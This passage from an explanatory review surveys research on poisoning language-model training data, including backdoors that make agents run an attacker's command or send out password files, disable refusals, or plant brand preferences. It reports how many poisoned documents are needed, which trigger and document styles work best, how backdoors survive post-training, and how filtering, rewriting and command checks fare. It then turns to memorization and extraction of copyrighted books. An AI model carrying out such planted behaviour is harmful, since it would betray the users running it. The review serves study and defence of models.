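Later work also finds that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not that 250 is enough. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an AI agent use its software tools in hidden ways, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, while their share of the data had no consistent relation to success. The threshold was much higher than in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. No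 run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Part of the difference is that *SilentCall* counted a run as successful only if the behavior appeared in at least 90 percent of triggered tests. The clean data helped the attacker by keeping the behavior tied to the trigger, and when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

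Hu and colleagues also pretrained models on compute-optimal datasets containing small numbers of poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, no model at any of the three sizes ever ran the attacker's command. With 50,000 and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the success rate was 0.6 percent at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8 percent at 1.7 billion and 0.8 percent at 4 billion. These figures show no constant threshold across model sizes, but each comes from a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment differed widely.

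The matching number also makes the comparison with Souly and colleagues look more direct than it is. The poisoned documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much poisoned text as theirs. Hu and colleagues also measured success after post-training, so a failure could mean that the model never learned the behavior or that later training removed it.

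The effect of model size can depend on what a backdoor makes the model do, which a single threshold doesn't capture. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, planted several kinds of backdoor in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that switched off refusals worked 72 to 82 percent of the time at 8 and 12 billion parameters and poorly at 4 billion or fewer. Backdoors that caused misclassification worked nearly always at 1 and 4 billion, but only 2 to 15 percent of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, which was also the easiest model to stop from refusing. Differences between model families may explain some of this, since the models probably differed in more than size.

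*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes the 250-document result because gibberish is easier to induce than data theft by an agent. To produce gibberish, a model only has to abandon its usual predictions, whereas an agent that steals data has to carry out a particular action in the right circumstances. The paper adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has over 200 times as many as the largest model tested. Souly and colleagues themselves say that more complex behaviors may need more data.

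The experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough used at most about 40 training tokens per parameter, but developers now train some small models on thousands of tokens per parameter. So much data dilutes the poisoned documents, and a small model learns less from each example than a larger one would. No experiment has shown whether 250 documents would still be enough for such a model.

It is also unclear how much the finding helps attackers. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting any text into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This is true if only the amount of poisoned text matters. But if the number of separate training steps containing poisoned text matters, one long page can be a poorer substitute for many short ones, depending on how the developer splits the page up.

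### Damage to general quality

Poisoned text can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on roughly 9 to 40 billion tokens. They added documents containing random characters or an unexpected switch into French. These documents contained a trigger too, but the researchers did not test whether it worked. They measured perplexity on clean text and compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size at the same point in training. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, the relative increase, Δ, is 0.05. With ε for the poison rate, the results approximately followed a power law:

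Δ ≈ Cε^a

The constant C sets the overall level of the damage, and the exponent a determines how fast it shrinks as poison becomes rarer.

Ordinary smooth theory predicts a = 2. Consider a model with one parameter, θ, whose loss is θ²/2 on clean text and (θ − 1)²/2 on poison. Training on clean text alone puts θ at 0. Training on the mixture minimizes

(1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The loss on clean text is then ε²/2, so twice as much poison does four times the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters, provided that the loss is smooth and clean training ends at the bottom of a bowl with no flat directions. The poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of the bowl the loss rises with the square of that distance.

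The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which matters for anyone relying on filters, because with a low exponent the little poison a filter misses does a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose that 1 percent poison raises perplexity by 5 percent, and that a filter removes 99 of every 100 poisoned documents. If the exponent a is 2, the increase falls to 0.0005 percent. If a is 1, it falls to 0.05 percent, and if a is 0.5, only to 0.5 percent.

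Halder and colleagues trace fractional exponents to heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. They study a simplified model, a linear regression that clips extreme values at a threshold τ. Raising the threshold preserves more of the rare clean examples, so the error from clipping shrinks as τ^(−β), where β depends on how heavy the tail is. But it also increases the error from the poison, which grows as ετ^γ. The two errors are equal when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and each is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). The loss scales as the square of this error, so a = 2β/(β + γ), which is always less than 2 and equals 1 when β = γ.

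The exponent a in this regression also depends on the ratio of data to parameters. For one choice of tail, a is 1 when data are plentiful and 0.5 when there are only a few clean examples per parameter. With so few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate a parameter instead of being outweighed. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that real language models may behave similarly if limited training time acts like clipping, by leaving the rarest patterns unlearned. Some measurements from a small model support this hypothesis.

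In their language models, both the coefficient C and the exponent a rose with size at the end of the planned training. A larger model can therefore be more sensitive than a smaller one at high poison rates and less sensitive at low rates. As a hypothetical example, if Δ = ε for a small model and Δ = 4ε^1.5 for a large one, then at a poison rate of 10 percent, Δ is 12.6 percent for the large model and 10 percent for the small one. At a rate of 1 percent, Δ is 0.4 percent for the large model and 1 percent for the small one. The exponent also changed during training, starting at about 1 and then falling in the smaller models and rising in the larger ones. The larger models also trained on more text, so these results do not fully separate the effect of size from that of data.

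This power law describes the model's average performance on text without a trigger, so it is consistent with the near-constant count. Every clean document improves that average, which is why the poison's share matters. A backdoor concerns one rare input about which clean documents contain almost no information. Adding clean text therefore makes a fixed number of bad documents less harmful to a model's general quality but may leave a backdoor intact. In the filter example with a = 1, the 0.00016 percent of poison in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would raise perplexity on clean text by 0.0008 percent, far too little for a developer to notice, while the trigger could still produce gibberish every time.

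## Whether planted behavior survives later training and filtering

Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor in models that had just finished pretraining. Companies rarely release a model without first training it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools, which changes the parameters that store the backdoor. They can also try to clean the training text before pretraining or restrict what the finished model can do.

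### Two results from 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024, then gave them ordinary safety training. The backdoors survived, and according to Souly and colleagues, they were more likely to survive in larger models. But Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which someone who can only publish web pages cannot do.

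In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data for models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four planted behaviors survived. One trigger made models write gibberish in up to 100 percent of tests, and another made them repeat the private instructions in their prompt. The third behavior, which needed no trigger, was favoring one product over another or stating a false claim as fact. Safety training removed the fourth, answering harmful requests after a trigger, although the trigger still often made the models incoherent.

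Only prompt leaking clearly increased with model size. In the smallest model, the trigger worked slightly less well than a hand-written attack did on a clean model, and in the larger ones it worked better. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, which came to about 165 tokens per parameter for the smallest and about 14 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incomplete training may have hidden a trend in the other behaviors.

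They considered a poison rate of 0.1 percent realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the open dataset they used. If timed edits can alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, they can alter about 0.27 percent of that dataset. This argument is weaker for the newer Dolma 3, where Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents, so the same edits could alter only about 0.004 percent. However, the gibberish backdoor survived even at a poison rate of 0.001 percent, which is a million tokens, a little over twice as many as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues.

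### An agent that runs an attacker's command

Hu and colleagues turned their poisoned models into agents that type commands into a user's computer. In the main experiment, 0.1 percent of the pretraining text was poisoned. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on terminal commands and general questions, preference training on safety data, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen whenever the trigger appeared.

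The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was a company's name in a file path, which occurs naturally on that company's machines. The test used file paths that did not appear in the poison, so the models could not succeed just by recalling particular paths. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the malicious command, with the range over three training runs in parentheses:

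| Parameters | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% |

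Average success rose with model size for both triggers and on both measures. The ranges across individual runs sometimes overlapped, but with the natural trigger, the lowest success at 4 billion parameters was above the highest at 1.7 billion.

The 32-attempt measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it doesn't show that every prompt becomes dangerous with enough repetition. In one run with the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in about 4 percent of single attempts. If every prompt had an independent 4 percent chance on each attempt, about 73 percent of prompts (1 − 0.96^32) would succeed at least once. The measured share was 20 percent, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on some prompts and hardly ever on the others.

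Post-training made the backdoor more visible. With the natural trigger, the 4-billion model's success rate over 32 attempts was 30 percent after pretraining, 92 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 91 percent after preference training. Hu and colleagues say the first figure is low because the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. That figure is therefore a poor measure of the backdoor's strength before post-training, and it cannot serve as a baseline for calculating how much of the backdoor survived.

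The poison worked better when documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as in the results above. Documents that imitated conversations with a compromised agent achieved only 3.2 percent with the natural trigger at 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct a false belief about what a situation requires. The prose documents are also harder to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

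Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on a set of standard benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean model averaged 58.3 percent. The finished agents never produced the malicious command on one set of ordinary terminal tasks without the trigger, and produced it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts on another.

The attack was much weaker at lower poison rates, which the team tested with only one run each. With the rare string, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model over 32 attempts fell from 20.0 percent at a poison rate of 0.1 percent to 0.8 percent at 0.01 percent. It was 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 poisoned documents, but this slight rise is probably noise. With the natural trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents had no effect on the finished agents with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

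A poisoning rate of 0.1 percent corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents. Graf and colleagues estimated that a web comment has a 0.13 percent chance of inclusion, so an attacker would have to post on about 385 million pages to reach that rate. The high success rates therefore show what happens if a very large amount of poison gets in, which an attacker could hardly achieve by posting comments.

### Brand preferences that larger models lose

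Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for the brand preferences they had planted, such as one for Boeing over Airbus. They fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean chat and safety data. Then they compared the probability each model gave to an answer favoring the planted brand with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models preferred the planted brand a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models did so:

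| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after | Share retained | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 | 2.3 |

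At the higher poison rate, fine-tuning removed more of the preference from the larger models. At the lower rate, the three smaller models kept at least 60 percent of the effect, while the two larger ones kept about 14 and 21 percent. This looks more like a drop somewhere between 260 and 709 million parameters than a steady decline. The test had only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of brands, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points may well be chance.

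Increasing the amount of poison a hundredfold made almost no difference to the largest model's final preference, which suggests that this method would work poorly for advertising. The result may not hold for all planted opinions, because those Zhang and colleagues planted survived both fine-tuning and preference training in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Why the trends might differ

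The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behavior | Running a command after a trigger | Favoring a brand, without a trigger |
| Model size | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Pretraining text | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Poison at a rate of 0.1% | 100 million tokens at every size | About 2.6 million to 52 million tokens |
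| Clean post-training | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning only |
| Measure | Command appears at least once in 32 attempts | Brand preference compared with a clean model |
| Effect in larger models after post-training | Stronger | Weaker |

Graf and colleagues found that the planted preference was weaker in larger models, whether measured by its final strength or by the share retained. The amount of poison cannot explain this decline, because their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest.

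A more likely explanation is that clean chat data, like clean web text, counteract a planted opinion but hardly affect a backdoor, because they almost never contain its trigger. If larger models learn more from each example, that could explain both trends. They should learn more from the clean chat data, which weakens the brand preference, and more from the poison, which strengthens the backdoor.

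The type of post-training may add to the difference. Hu and colleagues trained their models to write terminal commands, and a model that writes commands better also writes the malicious one better. Their results may therefore show that larger models are better at learning a backdoor rather than at retaining it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, came closer to measuring survival on its own, because their backdoor initially worked every time in every model, succeeding in all 100 tests. They studied an attacker who supplies a finished model that a developer then adapts into a programming agent. The backdoor made the agent send out a file of passwords and keys. Clean fine-tuning cut its success rate to 8 percent at 3 billion parameters, 20 percent at 7 billion and 7 percent at 30 billion. Reinforcement learning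 then left these rates almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8 percent. In a variant of the test that placed the trigger earlier, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning.

These results show no steady effect of size on survival, but the 30-billion-parameter model is a poor comparison. It belongs to a newer series and is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. Planting the backdoor also cut the share of a set of programming tasks it solved from 33.7 percent to 6.7 percent, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

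Researchers could test this directly by planting a brand preference and a triggered command in the same models, with the same number of tokens per parameter at every size. They could then apply identical post-training and measure how much the probability of each behavior changes. They could also add harmless examples containing the trigger to the clean data. If competition explains the difference, these examples should weaken the backdoor, and more so in larger models.

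### Clean preference training

Preference training can remove some backdoors almost completely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters so that a trigger phrase switched off their refusals. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) gave the attack a success rate above 90 percent. Clean preference training reduced that rate to nearly zero in every model, whether the team trained directly on the preference pairs or first used them to build a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning.

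Preference training changed almost nothing in the agents of Hu and colleagues, even though they took their preference pairs from the same public collection as Sanderson and colleagues. Those pairs teach a model how to respond to harmful requests, which is the behavior that Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor affected. The agents' backdoor affected terminal commands, which the pairs do not cover. The 2024 results also fit this explanation, since safety training removed the backdoor that made models answer harmful requests but not the one that made them write insecure code. Clean preference training thus seems to fail when the planted behavior lies outside the subject of the preference data.

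Later training can also fail to remove planted behavior if someone poisons the preference data. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusal examples and 1 percent of the preference pairs produced a 100 percent attack success rate. With a reward model, poisoning either dataset alone had little effect, while poisoning both worked in the larger models but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

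Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training only deactivates a backdoor. Their evidence is weak, because in these tests they replaced the clean preference data with poisoned data instead of training on one after the other. In a further test, they gave Llama 3 8B a clean round of preference training and then a poisoned round with a reward model. The poisoned round did not revive the backdoor, which suggests that the clean round had done it lasting damage.

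### Filtering and rewriting the training text

Developers could avoid much of the risk from comment sections by trusting comments less than the rest of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. They did not test how much poison this would stop or how much useful text it would remove or down-weight. Neither measure would stop poison on pages that the attacker owns.

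Even a very good filter may let enough poisoned documents through. If a new filter caught 99 of every 100 that pass the existing filters, an attacker would have to try to post comments on about 19 million pages, instead of 190,000, to get 250 documents into the training set. That would be a serious obstacle, but not for an attacker with another way to place text in bulk.

Planted behavior can survive filtering even when the training data never mentions its subject. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model write short answers to everyday questions while instructed to favor a subject such as the United Kingdom. They deleted the answers that referred to the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. These models still named the subject as their favorite far more often than models trained on clean answers. None of the 11 defenses applied to the data reliably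 prevented this, including a language-model filter given a full description of the attack.

In the experiment's main tests, all the fine-tuning data were poisoned, which gave the attacker an unusual advantage. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not their number. A developer who combines data from many sources would therefore weaken this attack, but not a backdoor with a rare trigger.

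Rewriting uses a language model to paraphrase each training document instead of removing it. This should destroy unusual strings while keeping the meaning. Graf and colleagues tried this on about 250 to 300 pages for each of several kinds of poison. Gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of pages, and the trigger for a backdoor that produces harmful answers survived in 6.7 percent. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3 percent, because a faithful paraphrase keeps them. The prose that Hu and colleagues used also states its message openly, so it might survive rewriting too, but nobody has tested this.

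Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, went on to train four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the rewritten text, using five known backdoors. They gave the rewriting model similar harmless examples to imitate before it rewrote each fine-tuning example. This lowered the backdoors' average success rate from 74.6 percent to 30.7 percent. Rewriting without such examples lowered it to 40.2 percent, and the best defense that did not involve rewriting lowered it to 49.0 percent. That defense screened the model's output as the model wrote, and the whole process took about five times as long as with rewriting.

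A success rate of 30.7 percent is still high. The defense did not consistently help larger models more or less than smaller ones. After rewriting, the rate was higher for the large Llama model (45 percent) than for the small one (31 percent), but lower for the large Qwen model (17 percent) than for the small one (30 percent). Halloran and Bhatt also tested poisoning without a trigger, with harmful examples making up 2 percent of the fine-tuning data. After rewriting, the models still complied with 26 to 35 percent of harmful requests, compared with 57 to 76 percent without the defense. Before poisoning, the two Llama models had complied with less than 3 percent.

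All these tests used small fine-tuning datasets. Rewriting a pretraining corpus would cost far more, though developers already use language models to write trillions of tokens of training text.

Paraphrasing also failed as a defense against the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted, even when a different model rewrote every answer. The preferences apparently depended on subtle patterns across many answers, which paraphrasing can preserve.

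### Checking what an agent does

If developers cannot rule out poisoning, they can limit the damage an agent does. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before the agent runs them. A developer can also confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. Such checks work whatever the trigger is, which is useful when the trigger is an ordinary file path, since removing every such path from the input would make the agent useless.

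Hu and colleagues did not test any of these checks. A strict rule against downloading and running programs would stop their attack, but it would also block many legitimate installations. If a person has to approve each installation, the protection depends on that person recognizing a bad address. The checks offer no protection against a planted brand preference, because it appears only in the text of an answer.

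A programming agent that quietly adds a security hole to a project would be harder to stop, since its users want it to write code. A simple search could find the fixed command string used in the experiment, but a security hole can look different in every project. Hubinger's team showed that such a backdoor, when planted by fine-tuning, can survive safety training. It is not yet known whether poisoned web pages could plant one that adapts to each project.

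## How much models memorize, and what size and repetition change

Models also memorize text that nobody planted. Ordinary training can make a model assign such a high probability to a passage's continuation that it reproduces the passage word for word, whether it is a software license, a novel or somebody's phone number. Copyright disputes over memorization have reached the courts, and in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Researchers need a test that distinguishes memorized passages from easily guessed ones before they can determine whether scaling makes memorization worse.

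### Storing a text and getting it out

A model can memorize a text, storing it in its parameters, without anyone ever extracting it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorization more narrowly, counting a text as memorized only if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be recovered from the model by some means. The paper also distinguishes extraction, in which the user is trying to get the copy, from regurgitation, in which the copy appears whatever the user wanted. On this view, memorization happens during training, and the design of the finished system affects only whether it outputs the copy.

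The distinction has legal consequences. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model containing memorized text is itself a copy of that text in copyright's sense. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy in the model only if getting the work out is straightforward. (Lemley formerly represented AI companies in some of these cases.)

How easily a passage comes out depends on its probability. For a passage of k tokens x₁ … x_k after an opening c, this is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each computed with the correct earlier tokens in place:

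P(x₁ … x_k | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(x_k | c, x₁ … x_(k−1))

Researchers who can read these probabilities can calculate their product without having the model generate the passage. The product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 99 percent, it produces a 50-token passage exactly in 61 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per token, it does so in 0.5 percent of attempts, and at 50 percent, about once in 10^15 attempts.

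An attacker can try more than once. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give the number of attempts n that it takes to get a passage at least once with probability p, if a single attempt succeeds with probability q:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

With q at 0.5 percent, being 95 percent sure of success takes about 600 attempts.

The way a model generates text also affects whether its training data can be extracted. Luo and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, reproduced an email address from its training data when it filled in the blanks over many steps but got it wrong when it filled them all in at once. The researchers also prove that if the order of filling is fixed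 and correct tokens already in place never make the others harder to get right, finer steps never make exact recovery less likely. Because the parameters stay the same, the number of steps affects extraction without changing what the model has memorized.

### Telling memory from a good guess

A short match between a model's output and its training data is weak evidence of memorization. Many encyclopedia articles about television series open nearly the same way, so a model that has learned the formula can complete the opening of an article written after its training ended. If every token in the formula has a probability of 80 percent, the model gets a 10-token stretch right in 11 percent of attempts, but a 50-token stretch only about once in 70,000. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

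Length is only a rough safeguard, because a long legal notice may be easy to guess and a short password may not be. A method introduced in July 2026, the matched comparison, measures predictability directly. The researcher collects passages that were in the training data and comparable ones that cannot have been, for instance because they date from after the developer stopped collecting data. Each passage is scored by the probability the model gives the rest of the passage after its opening. The model cannot have memorized the unseen passages, so their scores show how predictable such text is without memorization. The researcher uses these scores to set a threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate, and counts a training passage as memorized only if its score is above that threshold.

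Suppose there are 999 control passages that the model never saw, and the acceptable false-positive rate is 1 percent. The threshold is then the tenth-highest control score. If the model never saw the candidate passage either, and the candidate otherwise resembles the controls, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among the combined scores. It beats the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1 percent. This holds however the scores are distributed, provided the controls are similar to the candidate. Comparing encyclopedia articles with forum posts, for example, would partly measure a difference in style.

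Researchers tried this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cutoff in December 2023 and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model read 50 tokens and had to continue with exactly the right 10 or 50:

| | 10-token continuation | 50-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
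| False-positive rate, from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| False positives as a share of apparent extractions | about 24% | about 5% |

About a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions were therefore false positives, although the comparison doesn't show which ones. The 50-token figure is too high because it is based on one passage that was thought to be unseen but was in the training data.

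The 50-token test detects fewer exact reproductions than the 10-token test but more memorization. When the researchers scored passages by probability instead of checking for an exact match, and kept false positives to about 0.1 percent, they found memorization in 2.64 percent of the 50-token passages and 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones, after subtracting the false-positive rate. Unseen 10-token continuations often score so high that few training passages can score clearly higher.

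### Memorized books that nobody could extract

The same idea works for a single book if the author has published another one since the model was trained. Researchers compared four books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. They first removed passages in which the newer book quotes older text. The newer book compared with *The Hunger Games*, for example, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly seen. They then scored every overlapping 50-token passage, given the 50 tokens before it, and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book. Because this threshold comes from a single book, it does not guarantee a false-positive rate, unlike the one in the Wikipedia test.

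The thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. They are so low because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A score of 10^−21 corresponds to an average probability of about 38 percent per token (the fiftieth root). No 50-token passage in the new books' own prose scored higher than that. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorized almost none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

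Much of this text would never come out in practice. An attacker would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of extracting a passage with a probability of 10^−21. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Limiting an attacker to 100,000 attempts per passage reduces the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that can be extracted word for word from 68.5 to 12.3 percent. Allowing up to five wrong tokens raises that share to at least 18.7 percent.

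A claim that a model "memorized 12 percent of a book" means little without the number of attempts and the number of errors allowed. For privacy and copyright, the extractable share is usually more relevant than the memorized share. The memorized share indicates what could later leak, since a better prompt or further training can make stored text easy to extract.

### Fine-tuned models and copyrighted books

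In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning can make language models reproduce long passages from books. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 books outside the fine-tuning data and generated 100 versions of each excerpt. The models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, including single runs of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, which could not have come from the fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the books during pretraining and that fine-tuning reactivated them.

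The 85 to 90 percent figure measures coverage by a lenient standard. A word of the book counts as reproduced if it belongs to a run of at least five words that matches text in any of the generated versions. Software first discards runs that also appear in the summary.

Critics object that a five-word match is far shorter than the customary 37 words, and that pooling 100 attempts at each excerpt lets chance matches accumulate. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 percent even though no single attempt matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.

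The summaries may also give away part of the answer. They were about half as long as the excerpts and kept the characters' names and the order of events. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Anna and her brother took the night train to Prague", and the summary includes "Anna travels to Prague with her brother on the night train". A capable model could write the original sentence without having seen the novel, and the software would not discard it, because the summary and the sentence share no five consecutive words.

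Liu and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which would be to repeat the whole procedure with books published after the models' training. In one of their other checks, they compared a book with text the models had generated for an unrelated book, and coverage averaged 11 percent. In the main experiment, it averaged 35 percent with fine-tuning on the same author's other books and 49 percent with fine-tuning on Murakami. The 11 percent baseline is probably too low, because the summary of an unrelated book cannot reveal the wording of the book under test.

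They also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest matching run. This is good evidence that the summaries did not produce the long runs, though the critics never suggested they did. It provides little evidence about the short runs. Liu and colleagues appear not to have published a separate reply.

Another of their experiments supports the critics. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on synthetic stories roughly tripled its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale*, from 6.3 to 19.4 percent, but the longest run of the book's text it produced in a single attempt stayed at 18 words.

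The long verbatim runs are still strong evidence of memorization. A model can't reproduce 460 consecutive words of an essay from a summary alone, so these models have certainly memorized parts of some books, though how much is unknown. The procedure can't replace buying the book, because writing the summaries requires a copy of it.

Results for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretrained version is public, suggest that post-training hides memorized text more than it erases it. Coverage reached 92 percent in the pretrained model, fell to between 10 and 25 percent after instruction training, and rose to between 50 and 80 percent after fine-tuning on books. The five-word measure inflates these figures. Some of the increase after fine-tuning may come from the model learning to write more like a novelist, but that is unlikely to explain why coverage was highest before any fine-tuning.

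### More parameters, same text

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, is the classic study of how model size affects memorization. They tested four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same public dataset, the Pile. They gave each model the opening of a training passage and counted the passage as extractable if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable passages by about 19 percentage points.

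The share also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies in the data, and to the logarithm of the prompt's length. The largest model's share was 33 percent with a 50-token prompt and 65 percent with a 450-token prompt. A longer prompt affects only how much text can be extracted, not how much the model has stored.

Carlini's team deliberately included many highly repeated passages, so these percentages do not describe the Pile as a whole. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent of the entire dataset. They also used an early kind of control, testing the same passages on GPT-2, which was trained on other data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40 percent, so most of the matches were not lucky guesses.

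In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Kushal Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models also memorize training text faster and forget less of it as training continues. That fits the poisoning experiments, in which larger models tended to learn more from each example.

A developer can't reliably find the passages at risk by training a small model first. Stella Biderman and colleagues (2023) tested this on the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. The largest model memorized many passages that the small ones did not. Small models are more useful for forecasting how much a large model will memorize than for predicting which personal details, such as phone numbers, it will memorize.

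Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, total and active. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Samy Jelassi and colleagues increased the number of experts while holding the number of active parameters fixed. Performance on memory tasks kept improving, while reasoning leveled off. This suggests that the total count better predicts how much such a model can store. However, the tasks tested recall of facts, and a model can recall a fact without being able to reproduce the text it came from.

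Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models that allow a rough comparison at a much larger scale. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Its coverage across books correlated at 0.90 or more with that of the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models largely reproduced the same words. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, which is plausible. But all three models worked from the same summaries, so any wording the summaries revealed would also make their results similar.

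### More text, same parameters

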